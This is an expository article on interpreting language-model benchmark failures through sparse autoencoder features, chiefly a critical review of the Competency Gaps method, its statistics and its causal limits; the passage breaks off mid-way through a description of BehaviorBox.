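# Using Sparse Autoencoder Features to Explain Differences in Model Performance

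## Features, performance differences and causes

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts those numbers into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any one token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a programming language or a polite refusal, and researchers give them short labels. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scored answers, show where the model succeeds and fails. Researchers compare these results with the active features to find features that correlate with failure, hoping to learn why a model fails as well as how often.

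In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ten benchmarks. They scored each feature by the model's average performance on the questions where the feature was active, giving more weight to stronger activity. "Historical date and time period formatting" and "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions" were among the lowest-scoring features. The researchers took both as signs of a weakness with time that earlier work had noticed anecdotally.

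Such a result could have several different causes. Dates in the text may make a question harder. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) showed that tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often break "20250312" into "202", "503" and "12", none of which is the year or the month. Heavy splitting was associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones. Alternatively, the text may cause no difficulty but the model may handle dates badly, for instance if the feature pushes later layers toward a wrong year. Or hard questions may happen to contain dates. A question about an obscure treaty usually includes a year, and a model that never learned about the treaty will fail with or without the year. Bohacek and colleagues concede that their scores cannot exclude this last possibility. A developer would want to know the cause,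 because reformatting dates won't help a model that lacks the historical knowledge.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, likely because the model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). An SAE is meant to separate the features by rewriting the vector in terms of a dictionary with far more entries than the vector has numbers.

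Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer. The encoder turns it into a list $z$ with one activity per feature:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature and measures how far $x$ points in a particular direction, after subtraction of a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. A second offset, $b_{\text{enc}}$, raises or lowers the bar for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

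$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each feature has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it contributes when active. If the "dates" feature has activity 3, the rebuilt vector contains three times the "dates" direction. Experimenters can also use this direction to remove a feature's contribution from a running model (ablation) or add more of it (steering).

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small over a great many tokens:

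$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The other term adds up all the activities to penalize the SAE for each feature it uses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A high $\lambda$ leaves few features active but loses information, while a low $\lambda$ rebuilds the vector well but uses too many features for people to interpret. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest activities at each token, a design called TopK. This fixes the number of active features directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking all activities toward zero. They used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

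Few users need to train their own sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Whatever an SAE's design, its training loss has no term for human concepts or correct answers. An SAE can therefore contain a clear "dates" feature that is unrelated to how well the model answers questions.

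### From tokens to questions

An SAE produces an activation for every feature at every token, whereas a benchmark usually gives one score per question. Researchers have to pool each feature's activations across a question's tokens before they can compare the two, and the choice of pooling method can reverse a result. For example, a "dates" feature might be active on one token of a 20-token question A, at strength 5, and on ten tokens of a 100-token question B, at strength 2. Question B ranks as more about dates if researchers sum the activations (20 versus 5), but question A does if they take the mean (0.25 versus 0.20) or the maximum (5 versus 2).

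Bohacek and colleagues use the mean of each feature's activation across tokens, so that long questions do not dominate merely by being long. However, steady moderate activity and one large spike can give the same mean, as *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) explains. A sum preserves repeated weak activity, which helped slightly in *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of document search in which the maximum did consistently a little worse. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also uses a sum, but keeps only the most active features at each token before adding up. The maximum catches a signal that appears in only a few tokens, but this also makes it sensitive to outliers. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which applied pooling to a model's activations directly, the maximum worked best for detecting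 social and governance topics, while the last token alone worked best for environmental ones. These results do not suggest that any one method is right in general, and a link between a feature and failure that appears under only one method deserves some suspicion.

The choice of tokens to pool also matters. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes a pipeline that computes the mean and the maximum separately for the prompt and for the solution. This separation is valuable for studying causes because activity on the prompt comes before the answer, while activity on the solution may be a consequence of an answer that has already gone wrong.

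### Where labels come from

Dictionaries with tens of thousands of features are too large to label by hand, so researchers have another language model label them. The research group EleutherAI described a typical procedure in 2024. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collects passages on which a given feature is active, and marks the active tokens. A language model then reads the marked passages and writes a short description of what they share. One feature was active on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which the language model might describe as "idioms".

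Researchers can test a feature's label by checking how well it predicts when the feature is active. In detection, a scoring model is given the label and a mixture of passages, and picks those on which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, the scorer is given passages with tokens marked as active, some correctly and some not, and judges which markings are right. In simulation, an older method that takes far more compute, the scorer predicts the feature's activity at every token, and the predictions are compared with the real values. Labels can still be too broad or too narrow for a feature.

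All these tests examine the text that activates a feature, but not what the feature does once active. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. The feature made words such as "she" and "her" more likely as the next token, and the labelling model identified this effect only when given a list of the words it promotes. Shu and colleagues distinguish input-based explanations from output-based ones, which compare the feature's direction with the words the model can produce. A label made from input text, such as "dates", means that text containing dates tends to activate the feature. It does not show whether the model uses the feature to calculate with dates, or uses it at all.

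### Differences between questions, categories, languages and models

The performance difference that a feature might explain also varies between studies. The most fine-grained studies compare individual questions that a model answers correctly with those it does not. Others compare categories of questions. Bohacek and colleagues cite an analysis of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in which a model scored 54% overall but from 27% to 74% depending on the topic. The overall score hides this variation, but a gap between two topics can come from any difference between them.

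Causes are even harder to separate when comparing languages. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how badly tokenisers fragment dates with how well models do date arithmetic. More fragmentation went with lower accuracy in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but only weakly in English (−0.17). Bhatia and colleagues had found that models can reassemble the fragments of an English date as they process it. Fragmentation may well limit accuracy in Hausa, but models have also seen much less Hausa text in training, and the correlation does not separate the two effects.

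Features are hard to compare between models because a dictionary trained on one model has no ready counterpart in another. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis of Llama with the activations and SAE of Gemma 2 2B, they found similar themes but no one-to-one match between features. For example, Llama's "Explaining time requirements and duration" corresponded to a broader Gemma feature, "Dates and numeric sequences".

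### Three claims about the same feature

"The dates feature explains the errors" can stand for any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The prediction claim is that the feature's activity helps predict failure. This means that the probability of a wrong answer given the observed activity, $P(\text{wrong} \mid z_{\text{dates}})$, differs from the overall error rate, $P(\text{wrong})$. Scores and activity records are enough to support this claim, provided the link also holds on questions that were not used to select the feature.

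The text claim is that the property named by the label makes inputs harder. Testing it requires pairs of questions that differ in that property and as little else as possible, such as the same question with a date written as "20250312" and as "12 March 2025".

The feature claim is that the feature, inside the model, helps to produce the failure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for claims of this sort, in which $do(\ldots)$ means that an experimenter sets a quantity to a value instead of waiting for the value to occur. With $x$ for the question and $\mathbb{E}_x$ for an average over questions, the claim reads:

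$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\text{wrong} \mid do(z_{\text{dates}} := 0),\, x)\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\text{wrong} \mid x)\big]$$

The claim is that the model makes fewer errors when the "dates" feature is held at zero than when it runs as usual on the same questions. To support this, the experimenter must intervene in the model and show that zeroing randomly chosen features of similar size does not have the same effect.

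The difference between observing a zero and imposing one is easy to miss. Say a model fails 60 of 100 questions on which the feature is active and 30 of 100 on which it is silent. The 30% error rate for a silent feature comes from other questions, perhaps easier ones. It gives no idea how many of the 60 failures would disappear if the feature fell silent on the questions where they occurred. The situations from the beginning of this section all produce the same 60 and 30, and come apart only under intervention:

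| Situation | Feature predicts errors? | Errors when the date is reworded or removed | Errors when the feature is held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions happen to contain dates | Yes | No fewer | No fewer |
| Dates make questions harder, and the feature only registers them | Yes | Fewer | No fewer |
| The feature feeds a fault in the handling of dates | Yes | Fewer | Fewer |

"No fewer" errors can mean more errors. If the model needs the feature to read the date, setting it to zero will make the model less accurate, and a feature that seemed to cause errors will turn out to have been helping on difficult questions. Real cases will be messier than the table. The fault in the model's handling of dates may be in another feature or layer, in which case holding this one at zero changes nothing. Steering has a different limit. Raising the feature until the model makes mistakes shows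 that it can cause errors, but it may still play no part in the errors on the benchmark.

### Naming the quantity

Other research on how language models work internally also slips from one claim to another in this way. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if they could compute it exactly. Researchers should then check that it is identifiable, meaning that the evidence rules out competing answers. By that standard, the "dates" result identifies a correlation but not a cause. Asking more questions of the same kind would not identify a cause, because each situation in the table would fit the results equally well. The paper gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

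Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by Pearl's ladder of causation. The prediction claim belongs on the lowest rung, association, and the text and feature claims belong on the next, intervention. The top rung is for counterfactuals about a single case, such as the claim that the model would have answered this question correctly had the feature been inactive. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary interventions cannot support counterfactual claims without a model of what stays fixed between the two runs. That seems too strict for one prompt with random sampling switched off, because an experimenter can repeat the run with only the feature changed and check the answer. Their caution applies more strongly to claims about the concept than to claims about the feature. Holding one feature at zero does not establish what the model would have done had it never registered the date, because other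 features may also represent it.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study of how often wording goes beyond the evidence. About 53% used language that could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports, such as "encodes" for a result that shows only correlation. This figure is uncertain because language models did most of the annotation, and when seven of them classified the same claims, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, placing it on the top rung in its codebook and the lowest in its checklist. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers might interpret a sentence and does not show that the findings are wrong.

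The checklist is still useful. It covers the estimand, the rungs of the evidence and the claim, the alternative explanations still open, the robustness tests and the scope. For the Llama feature, the estimand would be an activity-weighted average score on ten benchmarks, and the scope would be one SAE at layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter model. The evidence is associational, and question difficulty remains open as an alternative explanation. This evidence supports the claim that Llama 3.1 8B scores poorly where the feature is active, but claiming that the model fails because of how it represents dates would require an experiment.

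## Scoring a model's features by its benchmark results

The low scores for dates and cooking times come from Competency Gaps, a method that turns a model's benchmark results into a score for every feature in its SAE. Bohacek and colleagues use it to look for features on which a model does badly ("model gaps") and features that a benchmark hardly activates ("benchmark gaps"). The first version of their paper, from December 2025, analysed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct on ten benchmarks. The revised version, which they presented at ICML in 2026, covers five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks.

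### From activity to a score

The calculation starts with one number for each feature and question. Let $x_{i,j}$ be token $j$ of question $i$, and let $|x_i|$ be the number of tokens in the question. The length-normalised activity of feature $c$ is its mean over those tokens:

$$\tilde{s}_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_{j} \mathrm{SAE}(x_{i,j}, c)$$

where $\mathrm{SAE}(x_{i,j}, c)$ is the feature's activity at that token. For ordinary benchmarks the tokens are those of the question, so the activity comes before any answer.

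The feature's score on benchmark $b$ is the model's average mark, with each question weighted by this activity:

$$\chi_{\text{model}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i} m_b(i)\,\tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\sum_{i} \tilde{s}_{c,i}}$$

Here $m_b(i)$ is the mark for question $i$, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right. A benchmark of four questions is enough to see how the formula behaves:

| Question | Activity | Mark | Activity × mark |
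|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2 | 0.3 |

The feature's score is 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.30, even though the model answered half the questions correctly. Question 4 doesn't affect the score because the feature doesn't activate on it. Question 1 has half the total weight, so answering it correctly as well would have raised the score from 0.30 to 0.80.

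A little algebra gives the gap between the two numbers:

$$\chi_{\text{model}}^{(b,c)} = \text{accuracy} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, \tilde{s}_c)}{\text{mean}(\tilde{s}_c)}$$

The covariance is positive when the feature tends to be more active on questions the model gets right, and negative when it tends to be more active on those it gets wrong. In the small example, dividing the covariance of −0.05 by the mean activity of 0.25 gives −0.20, which lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.30. A feature's score on a benchmark therefore reflects only the model's overall accuracy and the association between the feature's activity and correct answers, so it falls under the prediction claim.

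The researchers rank features across a whole suite by averaging each feature's score over all the benchmarks in which it is active. Every benchmark has equal weight, regardless of how many questions the feature's score is based on. If a feature scores 0.60 over 2,000 questions in one benchmark and 0 on a single question in another, its overall score is 0.30. For the three models added in the revision, Bohacek and colleagues list only features that are active in at least five benchmarks and have scores based on at least 50 questions, which helps prevent a few questions from distorting the ranking. The first version states no minimum for its Llama lists. A feature that is active mainly in hard benchmarks can also get a low average simply because the model does poorly on those benchmarks.

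### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark coverage uses the same activity but ignores the marks:

$$\chi_{\text{bench}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i} \tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i} \tilde{s}_{c',i}}$$

The numerator is the feature's total activity in the benchmark, and the denominator is the same total for the average feature in the dictionary $C$. The feature in the small case has a total of 1.0, so if the average feature's total were 0.25, the coverage would be 4. The researchers then average the feature's coverage over the suite, counting a benchmark as zero if the feature is inactive in it. They call a feature missing if this average falls below a tiny threshold. Of the remaining features, they call the bottom tenth underrepresented and the top tenth overrepresented.

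Unlike the performance score, coverage depends on how strongly a feature tends to be active. If a feature's activity doubled everywhere, its score would stay the same but its coverage would roughly double. A feature that is usually strongly active will therefore look better covered than one that is active just as often but more weakly.

In the first version, a few features dominated the ten benchmarks and most had low coverage. "New conversation or topic segment boundary marker" was near the top, which makes sense because every prompt has a beginning. Gemma's list has a similar feature, "The start of a document". "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams" was also near the top, which is harder to explain because the benchmarks consist of maths, logic, factual and social questions. That feature is probably active on something more common than its label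 suggests.

The first version also found 314 features, about 1% of Llama's dictionary, missing from the whole suite. They include "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Every benchmark except Vectara, a test of factual accuracy, missed at least 30% of the dictionary. A benchmark doesn't need to cover topics unrelated to its purpose, so the researchers asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the missing features that belonged within each benchmark's purpose. From AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, it picked "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". Gemini judged the features by their labels, but an exam question can require a careful assessment of evidence without containing the kind of text that activates the feature.

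A feature can turn up as missing only if it is in the SAE's dictionary. The interpretability company Goodfire released Llama's SAE for general use in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). Before the release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features, some because they were never active and others because they were harmful, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. The list of 314 therefore can't be used to tell whether the benchmarks neglect the subjects of those harmful features. *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, has a similar limit. It uses missing SAE features to define gaps in a dataset and proves that SAE coverage is exact "by construction", but the proof concerns the features in the dictionary and holds whether or not their labels are right.

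The best evidence for the coverage measure is in the revised version, where Bohacek and colleagues checked some results against the benchmarks. They used Qwen3-4B to analyse SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. "Compilation" and "computer security" had low coverage, and none of the twelve software projects in SWE-Bench is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they looked for pairs of features that were hardly ever active together. The pair "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" suggested that the Cuban Missile Crisis might be missing, and "Historical events and organizations" and "Saudi Arabia/Middle East" suggested the same about the Arab Spring. They searched MMLU by keyword and reviewed it manually, and found no question about either event.

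Both absences are real, and the overall MMLU score would not have revealed them. But Qwen's dictionary has more than 150,000 features, which form more than ten billion pairs, and nearly all of those pairs must be rare. Two sensible examples do not show what share of the rare pairs reflect real omissions. A claim about coverage still needs less evidence than a claim about a gap between models, because anyone can confirm that a topic is missing by reading the questions.

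### The strongest and weakest features

Llama's highest-scoring features in the first version were about programming and being helpful. They include "Iteration or traversal through sequences in programming", "The assistant is about to provide an illustrative example" and "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". None of the ten benchmarks tests coding, so the programming feature must have been active on other kinds of question, perhaps ones with lists or a regular structure. Its high score is therefore not evidence that Llama programs well.

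The lowest-scoring features included the time features, two about refusing requests and keeping professional boundaries, and others about palindrome-checking code, the addition operator and appeals to intuition. Bohacek and colleagues present the intuition features, such as "Intuitive understanding and natural ease of use", as a previously unstudied weakness. They illustrate it with two questions that Llama got wrong, one from LogicBench, a logic test, and one from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Two selected failures are weak evidence of a problem with intuition, since Llama may have failed because the questions were hard.

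One low-scoring feature had the label "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", and the first version lists it as a weakness in image manipulation. But Llama 3.1 8B is a text-only model. The researchers found that the texts that activated the feature were metadata about image editing, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. The low score therefore applies to questions with similar text, although the label alone would suggest that it measures a visual skill.

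The revision allows a comparison across five models. The Llama examples below come from the first version.

| Model | Source of features | A high-scoring feature | A low-scoring feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SAE, layer 19 | "Iteration or traversal through sequences in programming" | "Historical date and time period formatting" |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | SAE, layer 20 | "Code constructs or reserved keywords in programming languages" | "Dates and numeric sequences" |
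| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SAE, layer 20 | "LaTeX math code" | "multi-digit numbers" |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | SAE, layer 16 | "Months of the year" | "Invention and innovation" |
| Qwen3-4B | Transcoders | "Hedging" | "Time-related words" |

Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they learn to predict the output of part of a model from its input. Bohacek and colleagues note that Qwen's low score for time-related words is similar to the result for Llama. However, "months of the year" is among Mistral's highest-scoring features. The results for code are also inconsistent, since "code snippets" scores low for Qwen and C# code blocks score low for the DeepSeek model. The dictionaries and labels differ too much for Mistral's result to rule out a shared weakness with time, but the results across the five models don't consistently show one either.

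The researchers suggest that the DeepSeek model handles the surface forms of mathematical reasoning well but the substance badly. Its high-scoring features include those for LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and for the word "Alternatively" when it introduces another way to solve a problem. Its low-scoring features include those for multi-digit numbers and boxed numerical answers. The researchers call the pattern suggestive, which seems right, since questions with long numbers may simply require more arithmetic.

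### What a low score for polite refusal can mean

One of Llama's weakest features in the first version was "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". Bohacek and colleagues interpret it and its neighbours as a sign that models underperform on the opposites of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The weak feature could suggest that Llama is bad at refusing.

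The ten benchmarks can't test that. Two cover factual accuracy, two maths, four reasoning and two social bias. A model scores points for correct answers, and a refusal is rarely the correct answer. The low score means only that Llama tended to answer wrongly when this feature was active on the text of a question.

A refusal feature could be active there for several reasons. The bias benchmarks, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, contain stereotypes that could well activate it. If Llama then declined to answer a harmless question and was marked wrong, the problem would be that it refuses too much, and training it to refuse more would make that worse. The feature might also be faintly active on ambiguous questions, which are hard for reasons unrelated to refusal. Finally, the label may not fit exam questions. Goodfire trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, so a label that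 begins "The assistant needs to" probably describes the feature's role in a chat.

The coverage results give a further reason for doubt. A feature for keeping professional boundaries in roleplay was among the ten worst covered in the first version, and the researchers conclude that the benchmarks neglect polite refusals. They suggest this explains the low scores, because developers overlook weaknesses that benchmarks don't measure. Developers may do so, but if the benchmarks rarely test refusals, the scores for refusal features are probably based on very little activity in those features.

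Real conversations would be a better place to look. Bohacek and colleagues also analysed data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. The mark is 1 if Llama's answer won, and the activity covers the answer as well as the prompt. Even in this data, "The assistant should reject inappropriate or NSFW requests" had some of the worst coverage. The dataset they cite dates from 2023, a year before Llama 3.1, so its "Llama" is presumably an older model.

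The revision partly addresses this problem by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each feature would plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. It found 34.5% of Llama's features relevant to Vectara and 9.8% relevant to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Users can recompute the scores from the relevant features alone, which should stop a refusal feature from getting a low score because of mistakes in arithmetic. Gemini bases its judgments on the labels alone, so the filter cannot correct a wrong label.

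### Fewer questions and another model's features

Bohacek and colleagues support their scores with several checks. First, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the questions in every benchmark. The paper's original version reports standard deviations of 0.014 for Llama's performance scores and 0.025 for coverage. The revision reports 0.012 and 0.011, respectively, for Gemma.

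These figures understate how much the scores would vary on new questions, because any two of the 100 runs share most of their data. For a simple average, dropping a fraction $d$ of the questions at random gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/(1-d)}$ times the usual standard error. With $d = 0.2$ the factor is 0.5, so a new question set of the same size would move Llama's scores by about 0.028. That is still small for a typical feature, although features active on only a few questions will vary more. The check is good evidence that the scores don't depend on a handful of questions, but it doesn't explain why they are low. If obscure history questions tend to contain dates, that will also be true in a random 80% of the benchmark, and the dates feature will get the same low score every time.

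The second check repeats the Llama analysis with Gemma's activations and SAE. The two distributions of scores had similar shapes and medians, and the researchers matched several features by their labels. They matched Llama's "Legal reasoning and argumentation patterns in multiple choice questions" with Gemma's "References to legal cases and procedural aspects of law", and both score high. Other matches are looser, such as "Mathematical differentiation operators and notation" with "Numerical values, counts or measurements". The paper does not report how many features have a match, and among tens of thousands of labels a reader can find a match for most themes.

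The researchers conclude that their method works even for a model without its own SAE. But Gemma's activations play no part in producing Llama's answers, so they cannot cause Llama's errors. If Gemma's features pick out the questions Llama gets wrong about as well as Llama's own features do, the most likely reason is that both sets of features describe the questions. Yet the first version says that model gaps identify "flawed or partial internal representations" in the model. Llama may still have such flaws, but this result is better explained without them.

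### Removing the most telling questions

For the third check, the researchers tried to change the scores on purpose. They took the 100 best-scoring and the 100 worst-scoring features and found the 100 questions on which each group was most active. In the first version, removing the questions for the best features lowered Llama's median feature score by 0.6%, and removing those for the worst raised it by 1.3%. In the revision, Gemma's median fell by 0.8% and rose by 0.5%, respectively. The questions made up less than 1% of the test data, and the researchers take the predictable changes as a sign that the scores contain meaningful information.

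The changes follow largely from the formula. Let $S$ be a feature's total activity on a benchmark and $\chi$ its score. Removing a question with activity $s$ and mark $m$ changes the score by

$$\Delta\chi = \frac{s\,(\chi - m)}{S - s}$$

This is never negative when $m = 0$ and never positive when $m = 1$, so removing a question the model got wrong never lowers the score, and removing one it got right never raises it. In the four-question case, removing question 1, which the model got wrong, raises the score from 0.30 to 0.60. Removing question 2, which it got right, lowers the score to zero.

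A feature scores badly when the model gave wrong answers to most of the questions on which the feature is most active. The researchers therefore removed mostly wrong answers in one run and mostly right answers in the other. Other features were active on the same questions, so their scores changed too, which moved the median. The same would happen with a meaningless dictionary. If someone gave every question a random activity for each of thousands of imaginary features, some features would score low by chance, and removing the questions on which they were most active would raise the median too.

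Even the size of the change is unremarkable. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the model gets half of them right, removing 100 wrong answers raises plain accuracy from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, without using any features. A fair comparison would be to remove the same number of wrong answers at random and check whether removing the questions chosen by feature moves the median further. The paper reports no such control.

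Bohacek and colleagues call this check an "adversarial ablation", but it only removes rows from a table of results. Llama's activations and answers don't change, so the check cannot show that silencing a feature would improve any answer.

### Known weaknesses and a change of names

The researchers also compared the gaps they found with those found by two existing tools, garak and AutoDetect. Garak probes language models for security and safety problems. AutoDetect uses language models to write questions, adapt them to the tested model's mistakes and mark the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched each tool's categories to SAE features. For Llama, Competency Gaps recovered all three weaknesses that garak found and 42 of the 43 that AutoDetect found. For Gemma, it recovered all nine of garak's and all 43 of AutoDetect's.

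Competency Gaps flagged nearly every category, so its high recovery rates are weak evidence that its scores are informative. A method that flags every category will recover every known weakness, even if its scores carry no information. Of AutoDetect's 116 categories, Competency Gaps flagged 115 for Llama (the 42 shared weaknesses plus 73 that AutoDetect had missed) and all 116 for Gemma. Of the 11 garak categories in the comparison, it flagged nine for Llama and all 11 for Gemma.

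A category can count as a gap even when some of its matched features score well, which partly explains these totals. The number of gaps also affects them. The paper reports over 8,000 for Llama beyond AutoDetect's categories, and over 10,000 for Gemma, whose dictionary has only about 16,000 features. These counts are hard to reconcile with the formal definition of a model gap, which is a score below the same tiny threshold that defines a missing feature. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score above that threshold, so the comparison may have used a looser one.

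Only one check in the paper changes the model's input. In the revision, a feature labeled "Foreign languages, names" scored low for Qwen3-4B. Bohacek and colleagues wrote two versions of a logic problem, one with two unnamed people and one with people called Omar and Mahmoud, and ran each ten times. Qwen answered correctly in 80% of runs without names and 30% of runs with them. They describe this as direct evidence of a weakness with foreign names, and they credit Competency Gaps with "causal validation" when comparing it with other tools.

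Changing the input is the right kind of test for a claim about text, but this experiment is very small. Eight successes out of ten against three out of ten gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, which is weak evidence of a difference even for this one problem. Ten runs of the same prompt also cannot show that other problems would give similar results. The comparison lacks a version with familiar English names, so the drop could come from having to keep track of any names at all. Nobody altered the feature, so the experiment could not show that the feature helps cause the errors.

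### A source of hypotheses

Bohacek and colleagues say they use SAEs for "unsupervised hypothesis discovery." They list the usual weaknesses of SAEs, such as automatic labels and dictionaries that change with retraining, and offer the feature scores as a complement to overall benchmark scores. The method is clearly useful for this purpose because it searches tens of thousands of features without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. Its web application also lets users read the questions behind a score, which is how the researchers learned what the image-editing feature responds to.

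Their recommended workflow is less cautious. Developers run the analysis, have a language model group the low-scoring features into themes, add benchmarks for those themes, and retrain their own model on data that addresses the problems. The workflow doesn't test whether a theme is a real weakness before retraining. For the refusal features, such a test could be as simple as a few dozen requests the model should refuse, each paired with a similar but harmless request.

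## Comparing right answers with wrong ones, and one model with another

Competency Gaps takes a feature and averages the marks of the questions on which it is active. Researchers can also go the other way. They split the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong, and look for features whose activity differs between the two groups. This is called contrastive selection, and it uses the same records. If every mark is 0 or 1 and the model's accuracy is $p$, the covariance in the Competency Gaps formula equals

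$$\mathrm{Cov}(m, \tilde{s}_c) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where the two $\bar{s}$ are the feature's average activity on right and wrong answers. The two approaches therefore always agree on whether a feature goes with right answers or wrong ones. The groups can also be something other than right and wrong answers, such as faulty and repaired code, or the words that one model predicts better than another.

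### Four measures of a difference

Suppose a model gave four wrong answers and four right ones, and two features had these activities:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Feature B | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The simplest measure is the difference in means. Feature A averages 2 on wrong answers and 0.5 on right ones, a difference of 1.5. Feature B has a difference of 2 and ranks higher, although it was active on only one answer. Features with large activities tend to rank high on this measure.

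Cohen's $d$ corrects for scale by dividing the difference by $s$, the typical spread of activity within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{z}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{z}_{\text{right}}}{s}$$

For feature A, the squared distances from the group means add up to 8 for the wrong answers and 1 for the right ones. Dividing the total by 6 (eight answers minus two groups) gives 1.5, and the square root of that is $s = 1.22$. The group means also differ by 1.5, so Cohen's $d$ is 1.5 / 1.22, or about 1.22.

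The t-statistic also takes account of the number of answers in each group:

$$t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1/n_{\text{wrong}} + 1/n_{\text{right}}}}$$

With four answers in each group, feature A has a $t$ of 1.73. With 400 in each group and the same $d$, $t$ would be 17.3. A large $t$ is a sign that the difference is probably not zero, but on a big benchmark even a trivial difference can have a large $t$.

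The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher activity than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the feature doesn't help tell the groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For feature A, the wrong answer has higher activity in 12 of the 16 pairs and ties in 2, so the AUC is 13/16.

| Measure | Feature A | Feature B |
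|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| t-statistic | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The difference in means favours feature B, and the other three measures favour feature A. AUC also gives rare features low scores, because most SAE features are inactive on most text and so produce many ties. A feature that is active on 10% of wrong answers and no right ones has an AUC of only 0.55, even though every answer it is active on is wrong.

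### BehaviorBox: where one model predicts text better

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares pairs of models by how well each predicts the words of existing text, so it needs no questions or answer key. For every word, a separate model, Longformer, supplies an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the word in its context. Each of the two models being compared supplies the probability it gave the word given the preceding text. When a word has several tokens, BehaviorBox averages their embeddings and multiplies each model's probabilities for them. It then appends the two models' probabilities to the embedding, which gives each word a vector of 770 numbers.

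An SAE with 3,000 features then learns to rebuild these vectors, using an average of 50 features per word. It could do this fairly well without using the probabilities, which are only two of the 770 numbers in each vector. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scale the probabilities up to 70% of the vector's magnitude. When they tried 90%, about 60% of the features never activated. At high settings, features also tended to group words by the size of the gap between the two models' probabilities, regardless of what the words meant.

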